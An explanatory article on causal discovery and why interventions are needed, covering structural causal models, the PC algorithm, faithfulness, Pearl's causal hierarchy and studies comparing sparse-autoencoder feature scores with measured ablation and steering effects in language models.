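# Causal structure discovery inside neural networks, and why it needs interventions

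## Causal graphs, interventions and the inside of a neural network

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables in a system influence which others, such as which genes regulate one another or whether a higher minimum wage changes the unemployment rate. Causal representation learning is a younger field that deals with data containing only mixtures of the variables, as the pixels of a photograph mix together the positions and colours of the objects in it. A method has to recover the variables before it can determine how they influence one another. Researchers in both fields distinguish observational data, which they record while the system runs undisturbed, from data they collect after an intervention, which is a change someone makes to a variable from outside the system. Much of the theory concerns how many interventions a method needs and whether it needs one for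 every variable.

Researchers now ask similar questions about trained neural networks, which they can inspect and modify. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces this work to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off and observing what changed.

### Rules, arrows and noise

The standard formal object is the structural causal model. It lists the variables of a system and gives each one a rule that computes its value from its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, illustrate it with the weights, in grams, of a family of mice:

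- X₁ is a fair coin flip: 1 if both parent mice carry a genetic modification for extra weight, 0 if neither does.
- X₂ = 2X₁ + ε₂ is the father's weight, with noise ε₂ centred on 25.
- X₃ = 2X₁ + ε₃ is the mother's weight, with noise ε₃ centred on 20.
- X₄ = ½(X₂ + X₃) + ε₄ is the weight of their offspring.
- X₅ = X₄ + ε₅ is the weight of the offspring's own offspring.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: from X₁ to X₂ and X₃, from X₂ and X₃ to X₄, and from X₄ to X₅. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Squires and Uhler also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out an unlisted common cause, such as a well-stocked cage that makes several of the mice heavier at once.

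Anyone who runs the five rules from top to bottom a great many times gets weights that follow the observational distribution. It splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's direct causes:

P(X₁, …, X₅) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | X₁) · P(X₃ | X₁) · P(X₄ | X₂, X₃) · P(X₅ | X₄)

An intervention changes the rule for its target and leaves the other rules alone, so the resulting interventional distribution differs from the original only in the target's factor. Suppose a geneticist intervenes on the offspring's weight, X₄, which averages 23.5 grams without intervention. The soft and fixed-value cases below come from Squires and Uhler, and the random draw is added as an intermediate case.

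| Intervention | Rule for the offspring's weight | Average | Do the parents' weights still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½(X₂ + X₃) + noise centred on 0 | 23.5 g | Yes |
| Soft | ½(X₂ + X₃) + noise centred on −10 | 13.5 g | Yes |
| Perfect | A random draw centred on 15 | 15 g | No |
| Fixed-value | Exactly 15 | 15 g | No |

A fixed-value intervention is the extreme case of a perfect one and is usually written do(X₄ = 15). Papers use these terms differently. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) reserves "hard" and "perfect" for setting a variable to a constant, while Squires and Uhler allow a perfect intervention to leave some randomness and use "soft" for interventions in general. The important distinction for the theory is whether the target still depends on its causes, which is shown in the last column of the table.

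Setting a variable to a value is also different from observing that value. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts P(Y | X = x), where someone observes x and the causal relations stay in place, with P(Y | do(X = x)), where someone imposes x. In the mouse example, suppose an offspring happens to weigh 22.5 grams. That is the average for the young of unmodified parents, whereas the young of modified parents average 24.5 grams, so the probability that the parents carry the modification drops from 50% to about 21%. If the geneticist forces the offspring to weigh 22.5 grams, the probability stays at 50%, because changing the offspring's weight has no effect on the parents.

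### What the data can settle

A causal graph, hidden variable or effect size is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the variables or the units of measurement. All the models that are indistinguishable given the data form an equivalence class.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate identifiability with two iron filings, one magnetic and one not. Someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up will never find out which is which, so "the left one is magnetic" and "the right one is magnetic" belong to the same equivalence class. Testing the filings with a magnet would settle the question. Identifiability therefore always depends on what an investigator can do, which is why interventions have such a large place in the theory.

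### A network is already a causal model

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next list from it. A neuron is one position in such a list. Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a set of running vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), that every layer adds to. Together, these vectors make up the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately.

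This calculation fits the definition of a structural causal model with very little adjustment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. The input is the only source of randomness. Unlike a mouse's weight, an activation has no noise of its own, so a given input determines every activation and the output.

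McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, state the idea for transformers in a section title: "the compute graph is the causal graph". The architecture fixes the direction of some arrows, since activations at a later position in the text can never influence those at an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues caution that the graph describes the network's own machinery. They make no claim about the separate question of whether the network has also formed a causal model of the world behind its training data.

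Intervening in such a model takes a line or two of code. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and returns "true" when its output is above zero. On the input (false, true), its two hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so it returns "false". If an experimenter keeps this input but raises the first activation by 1.68, to 1.34, the output also rises by 1.68, to 0.48, and the network returns "true".

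Nobody can raise the same mouse twice, once with a genetic edit and once without. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input and subtract. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of a component z on some measure m of the output as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value that z takes by itself on input x, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter imposes. A component here is any part of the network that an experimenter can set, such as a neuron or an attention head.

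Three interventions on components recur in this literature:

- **Ablation** removes a component's activity, often by setting it to zero or to its average.
- **Patching** replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. Typically the experimenter copies an activation from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one and checks how much of the original behaviour comes back.
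- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to an activation vector, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, for example requests that a model refuses and requests that it grants.

Setting a neuron to zero is a fixed-value intervention. Patching in an activation from another input also cuts the component off from its causes in the current run. If the experimenter picks that input at random, patching is a perfect intervention with a random value, like the random draw for the mice. The terms overlap in practice, since the ablations of McGrath and colleagues insert activations from 15 other prompts. Steering is a soft intervention. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) uses the term "shift intervention" for adding an amount to a variable's equation while its causes still affect it, as in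 the edit that took 10 grams off the offspring. A steered activation likewise still varies with the prompt, but is shifted by the added amount.

### Known wiring, unknown variables

Researchers know the exact wiring of a trained network, can measure every activation without error and can set any of them at will. Geneticists have nothing like this access, but they do have a list of genes, whereas researchers have no corresponding list of variables for a network.

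Neurons are the obvious candidates for the variables in a causal graph of a network. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case as a neuron that would be strongly active at the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and push the output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. But many neurons respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and point to work in which neurons with several meanings arise even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

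Researchers have therefore turned to features, directions in activation space that they propose as meaningful units. A feature is a weighted combination of neurons, and an experimenter can ablate it or steer along it like any other component. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a list z of feature strengths and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

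‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The list is often four to eight times as long as the activation vector, yet only a small part of it is active on any one token; designs that fix the number commonly allow somewhere between 32 and 150 features. The recipe rewards sparse reconstructions, and it does not guarantee that only one good dictionary of features exists.

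Neurons are hard to read, and in the residual stream the choice of what counts as a neuron is also partly arbitrary. No operation there singles out the individual axes, and rotating the whole coordinate system, with matching changes to the surrounding weights, leaves the computation unchanged. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the later layers depend on s = (a + b)/2, which tracks the sentiment of a text, and on t = (a − b)/2, which tracks its topic. Setting a to zero is a perfect intervention on the first neuron, but it changes s to (s − t)/2 and t to (t − s)/2. It is therefore only a soft intervention on sentiment and topic, since each new value depends on both of the old ones.

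Searching for the right units by brute force is largely impractical, because a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, as Mueller and colleagues note, and infinitely many directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) therefore passes an activation vector through an invertible map and looks for interpretable dimensions in the new coordinates. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) instead starts with a hypothesis about a few high-level variables and tests whether interventions on matching features have the effects the hypothesis predicts. This approach is called causal abstraction.

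Two problems follow, and they need different theory. The first is causal discovery, which finds the influences among variables that are already given, such as neurons, attention heads or features assumed to be valid. The second is causal representation learning, which applies when the variables are hidden. It assumes that hidden variables c produce the measured data x through an unknown mixing function, x = g(c), and tries to invert g up to relabelling and rescaling of the variables. For a neural network, x is the activations. Joshi and colleagues observe that solving this second problem typically requires data from several interventions on the hidden variables themselves.

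### Setting an activation or changing the text

In this literature, "intervention on sentiment" can mean changing the input text or changing the network's activations. *MindCraft* (2025) gives an example of the first. A classifier labels "The movie was great" as positive. The experimenter replaces only "great" with "terrible", and the label turns negative. The experimenter can also record which activations change. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes the second kind, in which the experimenter leaves the text unchanged and either erases the part of activation space that carries sentiment or steers the activations towards the negative region.

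*CausaLM* (2020) draws a causal graph that distinguishes rewriting a text from setting an activation. In this graph, concepts shape the text, the text determines the network's internal representation, and the representation determines the output. Rewriting a review to change its sentiment intervenes at the start of this chain, and the activations are then measured. This shows which activations respond to sentiment, but some of those may have no effect on the output. Setting an activation intervenes in the middle of the chain. This shows whether the output depends on that activation, but not what the activation represents. It can also put the network into a state that no text would produce. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* sets out to construct the text that would correspond to a given change in the activations, which is needed only because the two operations differ.

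This difference affects how useful it is to be able to set any activation. When the hidden variables are concepts such as sentiment and topic, intervening on one means changing a concept, and editing a review comes closer to that than ablating a neuron does. As the example with a and b showed, ablating every neuron in turn is not the same as intervening once on every concept. An experimenter who knew the right direction could change sentiment alone from inside the network, but that direction is unknown. It is also hard to edit text so that only one concept changes. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method will recover something that corresponds to neither of them separately.

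## What observation reveals when the variables are known

Causal discovery is the easier of the two problems, because the variables are given and only the arrows are missing. Suppose as well that someone can measure every variable without error and has unlimited observational data. Two variables are already enough to defeat this person. Take two models whose noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and centred on zero:

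- In model A, X has variance 1 and Y = 0.6X + noise of variance 0.64.
- In model B, Y has variance 1 and X = 0.6Y + noise of variance 0.64.

The variance of Y in model A is 0.6² + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.6. Model B gives the same numbers with X and Y swapped. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models generate data with the same distribution. They still predict different effects of interventions, and both differ in this respect from a model C in which neither variable influences the other and a hidden common cause produces the whole covariance of 0.6.

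| Model | Mean of Y when X happens to be 2 | Mean of Y after do(X = 2) | Mean of X after do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X → Y | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B: Y → X | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C: hidden common cause | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on X distinguishes A from B and C, but distinguishing B from C requires intervening on Y. Assuming that the noise terms are independent rules out C in advance but doesn't distinguish A from B.

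The same problem arises when the variables are binary rather than normally distributed, as an example in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows. In one model, X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it with a 25% chance of error. In the other, Y is the coin flip and X copies it with the same chance of error. In both models, Y is 1 in 75% of the cases where X is 1. Forcing X to 1 leaves that figure at 75% in the first model but lowers it to 50% in the second.

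### What a third variable adds

With three or more variables, the pattern of independences can indicate causal direction. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other.

The mouse family contains all the basic patterns. Father, offspring and the offspring's own young form a chain. The weights of grandfather and grandchild are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among families whose middle generation weighs the same. The genetic modification and the two parents form a fork, and the correlation between the parents' weights also vanishes once the modification is known. The parents and their offspring form a collider, because both parents' weights influence the offspring's. Here, knowing the offspring's weight creates a correlation instead of removing one. The weights of unmodified fathers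 and mothers are independent, but among those whose offspring weigh 22.5 grams, the mother is more likely to be heavy if the father is light.

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991, turns these patterns into a procedure. On three variables U, V and W it runs as follows:

1. Draw an edge without an arrowhead between every pair.
2. Test each pair for independence with nothing held fixed, and remove the edge if the test finds independence.
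3. Test each pair that still has an edge while holding one neighbouring variable fixed (with more variables, then two, then three), again removing edges. For each removed edge, record which variables the successful test held fixed. These form the separating set.
4. Wherever U – V – W remains and U and W have no edge between them, look up the separating set of U and W. If V is absent from it, V must be a collider, so draw U → V ← W.
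5. Give an arrowhead to any other edge whose opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

Drton and Maathuis (2016), in *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*, work through both possible outcomes. If the data come from a collider, step 2 removes the edge U – W with an empty separating set, and step 4 directs the other two edges into V. If the data come from a chain, the edge U – W remains until step 3, where conditioning on V removes it. Because V is in the separating set, it is not a collider, which leaves three possible graphs: U → V → W, U ← V ← W and the fork U ← V → W. All three imply the same independence, so the algorithm returns U – V – W without arrowheads.

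Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. By the standard criterion, which Drton and Maathuis give, two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders X → Z ← Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts 25 possible graphs on three variables. Independence tests can single out only four of them, the graph with no edges and the three whose only edges form a collider, because every other graph shares its class with at least one more.

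| Edges | Graphs | Equivalence classes | Graphs alone in their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, forming a collider | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two, forming a chain or fork | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | 4 |

The algorithm does better on the five mouse variables, where it orients three of the five edges. The parents' weights become independent once the modification is held fixed, and the offspring's weight is not in that separating set, so it is a collider with an arrow from each parent's weight. Step 5 then orients the arrow from the offspring's weight to the next generation, since reversing it would create a new collider. The edges between the modification and the parents' weights stay undirected, so the class still includes a graph in which the father's weight determines whether the couple carries the modification. A geneticist would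 rule out that graph immediately. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that a user can give the algorithm such knowledge by forbidding particular arrows beforehand.

Dense graphs are much harder to orient from observation. In a complete graph, where every pair of variables has an edge, any two causes of a variable also have an edge between them, so no collider qualifies under the criterion. Every ordering of the variables gives a valid graph, with arrows running from earlier to later, and all these graphs are equivalent. For n variables there are n! of them, which is 6 for three variables and 3,628,800 for ten. Observation therefore can't determine the direction of any edge, which is why Eberhardt and his co-authors take the complete graph as the worst case when they count experiments.

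### When independence misleads

The PC algorithm assumes that the arrows in the graph and the independences in the data correspond in both directions. One direction is the causal Markov condition, which says that every independence the graph implies appears in the data. The graph implies that two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Holding fixed the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless the collider or one of its effects is held fixed.

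Faithfulness is the converse, that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Averin and colleagues show how it fails when two paths cancel. With numbers put in for their coefficients, the example is

Y = 2X + ε_Y

Z = 3Y − 6X + ε_Z

X influences Z both directly and through Y, but the two effects cancel. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 3ε_Y + ε_Z, which does not contain X. The PC algorithm therefore removes the edge between X and Z at step 2. Because Y is not in the separating set, it then returns X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the arrow from Y to Z. It implies that intervening to raise Y by one unit would leave Z unchanged, but Z would rise by three.

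Exact cancellation like this is a coincidence, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range produce it with probability zero. Near-cancellation is a more practical worry, since a finite sample may not distinguish it from exact cancellation. Drton and Maathuis cite work showing that faithfulness can be a restrictive assumption. Faithfulness can also fail without any fine-tuning of coefficients. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists "exclusive or" relations and deterministic ones alongside cancelling paths. If two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they differ, each pair of the three variables is independent. The PC algorithm therefore removes all the edges, even though the coins completely determine the third variable. But some violations do no harm. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based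 Causal Discovery* (2026) constructs a case in which an algorithm recovers the correct class because it never runs the one test that would have given a misleading result.

The algorithm also assumes that no common cause is missing from the data and that the tests give correct answers. Averin and colleagues regard the last of these assumptions as arguably the most fragile in practice. If a test misses a real dependence, the algorithm deletes a real edge, and the error spreads because later steps use the separating sets to orient other edges. Drton and Maathuis used a different method, which looks only for undirected edges, on 804 samples of the activity of 87 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. It estimated 352 edges, which included 24 of the 124 known interactions. Edges picked at random would almost never include so many, but the method still missed most of the known interactions.

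### The causal hierarchy theorem

Someone might hope that a cleverer method could extract from observational data what independence tests leave open. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that no method can do this in general. They sort questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Seeing:** what does a symptom indicate about a disease?
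- **Doing:** will an aspirin cure this headache?
- **Imagining:** was it the aspirin that stopped the headache, or would it have stopped anyway?

A structural causal model answers questions in all three layers. For a given model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher. The causal hierarchy theorem states that collapse almost never happens, meaning that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models therefore has probability zero of being one of them. Between observation and intervention, collapse never occurs, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

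Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment and a recovery that look unrelated. Half the patients take the drug, and the recovery rate is 50% with or without it. These data fit the obvious model, in which treatment and recovery are independent coin flips and the drug has no effect. They also fit a model in which hidden factors influence both who takes the drug and who recovers, and giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

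The PC algorithm can still infer some causal arrows from observation alone because it assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. The theorem allows any structural causal model, including the rival model in the drug example, which violates both assumptions.

The hierarchy theorem still applies when a causal model is built from neural networks, even though networks with enough capacity can approximate any function. Xia and colleagues proved this for what they call a neural causal model, which gives each variable its own network that computes the variable from its causes and random noise. They also proved that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it on all three layers. Fitting observations may not find this match, because other neural causal models fit them equally well.

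Xia and colleagues give an example about diet and blood pressure. In their data, 37.5% of people who eat a lot of vegetables have high blood pressure, compared with about 70% of the rest. In the true model, diet and blood pressure share a hidden cause, and 46.9% of people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a lot of vegetables. Xia and colleagues wrote down four neural models that reproduce the data exactly but predict 37.5%, 51.6%, 64.8% and 21.1% for the same intervention. In the second model, blood pressure influences diet. The third and fourth give the highest and lowest values the data permit. Knowing that diet influences blood pressure rules out only the second model.

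Measuring one more variable does settle this case. Suppose the data include sodium intake, diet affects blood pressure only through sodium intake, and the hidden cause does not affect sodium intake directly. Every neural model that is consistent with this graph and fits the data then predicts 46.9%. We can therefore sometimes predict the effect of an intervention without performing one, but only if we already know something about the causal structure.

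*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower limit on the error of doing without such knowledge. The limit depends on which two models, among all those that fit the observations perfectly, disagree on the largest share of interventions. In the worst case, any method that learns from observations alone has an expected error of at least half that share. More data of the same kind do not reduce the limit to zero if the interventions create situations that never occur in the data. The researchers also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the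 time, as often as colour-based labels did.

### Assumptions that do fix the direction

Models A and B are indistinguishable because their noise is Gaussian and their equations are linear. If the noise is not Gaussian, the data can reveal the direction. In an example from Drton and Maathuis, X is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and Y = X + ε, where ε is uniform over the same range. Regressing Y on X leaves ε as the residual, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives X = Y/2 + r, with residual r = (X − ε)/2. When Y is close to 0, r can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. When Y is close to its maximum of 1, both X and ε must be close to 0.5, so r is close to 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so the arrow runs from X to Y.

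This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It extends to any number of variables and identifies the whole graph, even if the graph is complete. The method fails with Gaussian noise because uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are always independent, so the residuals are independent of the predictor in both directions.

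Other restrictions on the equations can also reveal the causal direction. If the effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise, the residuals are typically independent of the predictor in one direction only, even when the noise is Gaussian. If the equations are linear and all the noise terms have the same variance, the cause in a two-variable model is the variable with the lower variance. These results are important exceptions to the pessimism above because they need no experiments, but they do require the assumed form of the equations to be right, or nearly so.

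A known order is the simplest exception. Knowing that X comes before Y rules out model B. Drton and Maathuis note that with more variables, regression can identify the direct causes of each variable among its predecessors. This again assumes that no common cause is missing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the hierarchy theorem still holds among models that share a fixed order in time, so the order alone is not enough.

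### Recorded activations

Neural networks seem able to use this last exception. The architecture fixes the direction of any influence between layers, so researchers don't have to choose among the n! orderings of a complete graph. They can also record the input and every activation, so hidden common causes need not be a problem.

The PC algorithm can fail on activations because they have no noise of their own. In a chain from the input X through activations H₁ and H₂, holding X fixed also fixes H₁, which makes H₁ trivially independent of H₂. The algorithm then removes the edge between H₁ and H₂, although it is real. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes this failure for deterministic relations in general. In this chain, the algorithm also removes the edge between X and H₂, because holding H₁ fixed fixes H₂.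 H₂ is left with no edges, as if nothing influenced it.

Leaving the input out of the analysis makes the activations look random, but it also makes the input a hidden common cause of everything in the first layer. Later activations are still exact functions of earlier ones. LiNGAM and related methods help little here because they use noise to infer causal direction, which is already known.

Regression on earlier activations runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that an early activation h passes unchanged into a second activation a, and that a later activation b reads from both:

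a = h

b = w₁a + w₂h

Suppose b = w₁a + w₂h, and a equals h in every recording. The recordings then determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, setting a to zero sets b to zero. If w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, it leaves b unchanged. Recordings from any number of prompts are the same in both cases, even though the order of the variables is known and all of them are recorded. The example is idealized, but the residual stream does give transformers parallel routes like these.

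*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers a milder version of this problem in climate data, where measurements at neighbouring grid points are nearly identical. Faithfulness can fail among the individual measurements while still holding among whole regions. Treating each layer of a network as a single variable does not restore faithfulness in this way, because each layer still exactly determines the next. Several algorithms account for deterministic relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the earlier ones recover the graph only up to an equivalence class.

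The limits on observation need not matter for individual neurons, because a researcher who has the weights can calculate the effect of any intervention. They do matter when the variables are features or concepts whose rules nobody has written down, such as when someone applies a discovery algorithm to SAE features. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to this situation, in which a simple high-level model represents a detailed low-level system. For all low-level systems except a set of measure zero, a high-level model can match everything observed in the system and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention.

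## Feature scores against measured effects in language models

Researchers who work with SAE features often choose them by observation, even though anyone with a network's weights can calculate what an edit to its activations will do. They run many prompts through a model, record how strongly each feature responds, and rank the features by how closely they track some behaviour, such as answering correctly. They then steer along the top features or ablate them, hoping to change that behaviour.

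Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether such rankings determine the effects of the interventions. They write H for the activations on a prompt, F(H) for an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) for the edit. The first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts, is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where the gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes. This treats the output as a straight-line function of the edit, which works for small edits and can fail for large ones.

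### What natural prompts leave open

Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (3, 2), with outputs 1 and 3. All three of these functions fit the recordings:

- F = x₁
- F = x₁ + 5(x₂ − 2)
- F = x₁ − 5(x₂ − 2)

Raising x₂ by 1 changes the output by 0 in the first case, 5 in the second and −5 in the third. Any other number could replace the 5, so the recordings are compatible with any effect.

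Guo and colleagues prove this in general. If the average edit has any component outside the space spanned by the differences between recorded activations, the recordings are consistent with every first-order effect, positive or negative. Correlations, rank tests and differences between class averages can't determine the effect, because they have the same values whichever function is correct. The causal hierarchy theorem allowed for hidden common causes, but this result holds even when someone records every activation and knows the order of the layers.

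The importance of the result depends on the prompts. If their activations varied in every direction, no edit would fall outside the space they span, and the result would not apply. Guo and colleagues analyse groups of at most eleven prompts, which span at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single text position has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lies outside the space. Larger groups would span more dimensions, so this figure partly reflects the study's design.

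### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

Unlike a correlation, a linear probe predicts how much an edit should change the output. The probe here is a least-squares line that predicts the output from a feature's strength. Its slope times the average change in the feature gives the predicted effect.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, H = (X, X), and the output is the second coordinate. A probe fitted to the first coordinate has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. But this edit doesn't change the output, which depends only on the second coordinate. This is the earlier example of a duplicated activation, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

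Guo and colleagues show that the difference between the probe's prediction ρ and the first-order effect α always splits into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

They give a small example of each term, in which the other two are zero:

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
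| Omitted-variable term, c | (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, e | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual appears when the response is curved. A line through the two recorded points of x³ has slope 1, although the curve has slope 3 at both. The omitted-variable term appears when other activations normally vary with the one the probe uses, but the edit doesn't change them. The edit-gradient covariance appears when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together. Ablation makes a bigger change the more active a feature is, and in the last row the output is sensitive only when the activation is 2. Steering by a fixed amount makes this term zero.

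The last row also shows the limits of the first-order effect. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, an average change of −½. The probe's prediction is correct here, and the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two. A fair test has to compare both predictions with the measured effects of interventions.

### Measurements in four models

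Guo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one published SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks covered factual recall, word puzzles, patterns within the prompt and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. Each probe compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to a whole task mostly detects differences between answers and lengths.

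For one set of features, which came from a feature-importance method that uses only recordings (FDFI), the median first-order effect of steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients doesn't explain such a large gap. Guo and colleagues simulated what noise would produce if the two quantities were equal, and in every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one.

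They also checked how often each method predicted the direction of an effect correctly:

| Intervention | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Small steering step, features with the largest probe coefficients | 100% | 50–79% |
| Steering by a feature's highest recorded activation, FDFI features | 95–98% | 65–83% |
| Ablating one FDFI feature | 91–97% | 17–35% |

The perfect score in the first row is unsurprising because the steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of less than 0.1%, and a gradient is almost certain to be right for changes that small. The second row is a harder test, at five times the highest recorded activation, and there the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most FDFI features.

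The probe's results for ablation are worse than a coin flip largely because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the final position in the prompt, so it predicts no change when someone ablates a feature that is active only at earlier positions, as many are. Probes that average over all positions almost never predicted zero, but the first-order effects were still typically only 6% to 30% of the predicted size.

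For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first raises this only to 0.353, while ablating the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the gradient to have done better than FDFI. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the lower-ranked feature raised the probability by only about 0.01.

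Observational scores are still useful for finding candidates. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features by several rules and ablated them on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI, another score based on observation alone, in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. The comparison also favours the gradient, because it judges features by their ablation effects, which the gradient estimates.

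The weights contain information about the effects of editing features that the recordings lack. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradient for a prompt, which can be used to estimate the effect of editing each feature in the layer. If the edits are small enough for the estimate to hold, there is no need for a separate experiment on every feature.

### Whether a network needs a feature

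Researchers knew before SAEs that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's accuracy did not necessarily match how important the information was for the task.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a similar test on SAE features that respond to a single word and so have an unusually clear meaning. They chose which features to ablate by comparing each feature's direction with the vectors that the model uses for words. This required only the weights of the SAE and the model, with no interventions or recorded activations. They then ablated each chosen feature and recorded the word's logit, the raw score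 that the model converts into a probability. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than it did for random features of similar strength, as expected.

A significant effect can still be small. The average logit drop was 0.52 for numbers and digits but 0.06 for content nouns. A drop of 0.06 lowers a word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. Some features also appear to have substitutes. With LlamaScope SAEs, 96% to 98% of the ablations left the word's rank in a provisional prediction from the same layer within twice its previous value. The figure was 62% to 71% for the two Gemma-2 models with GemmaScope SAEs.

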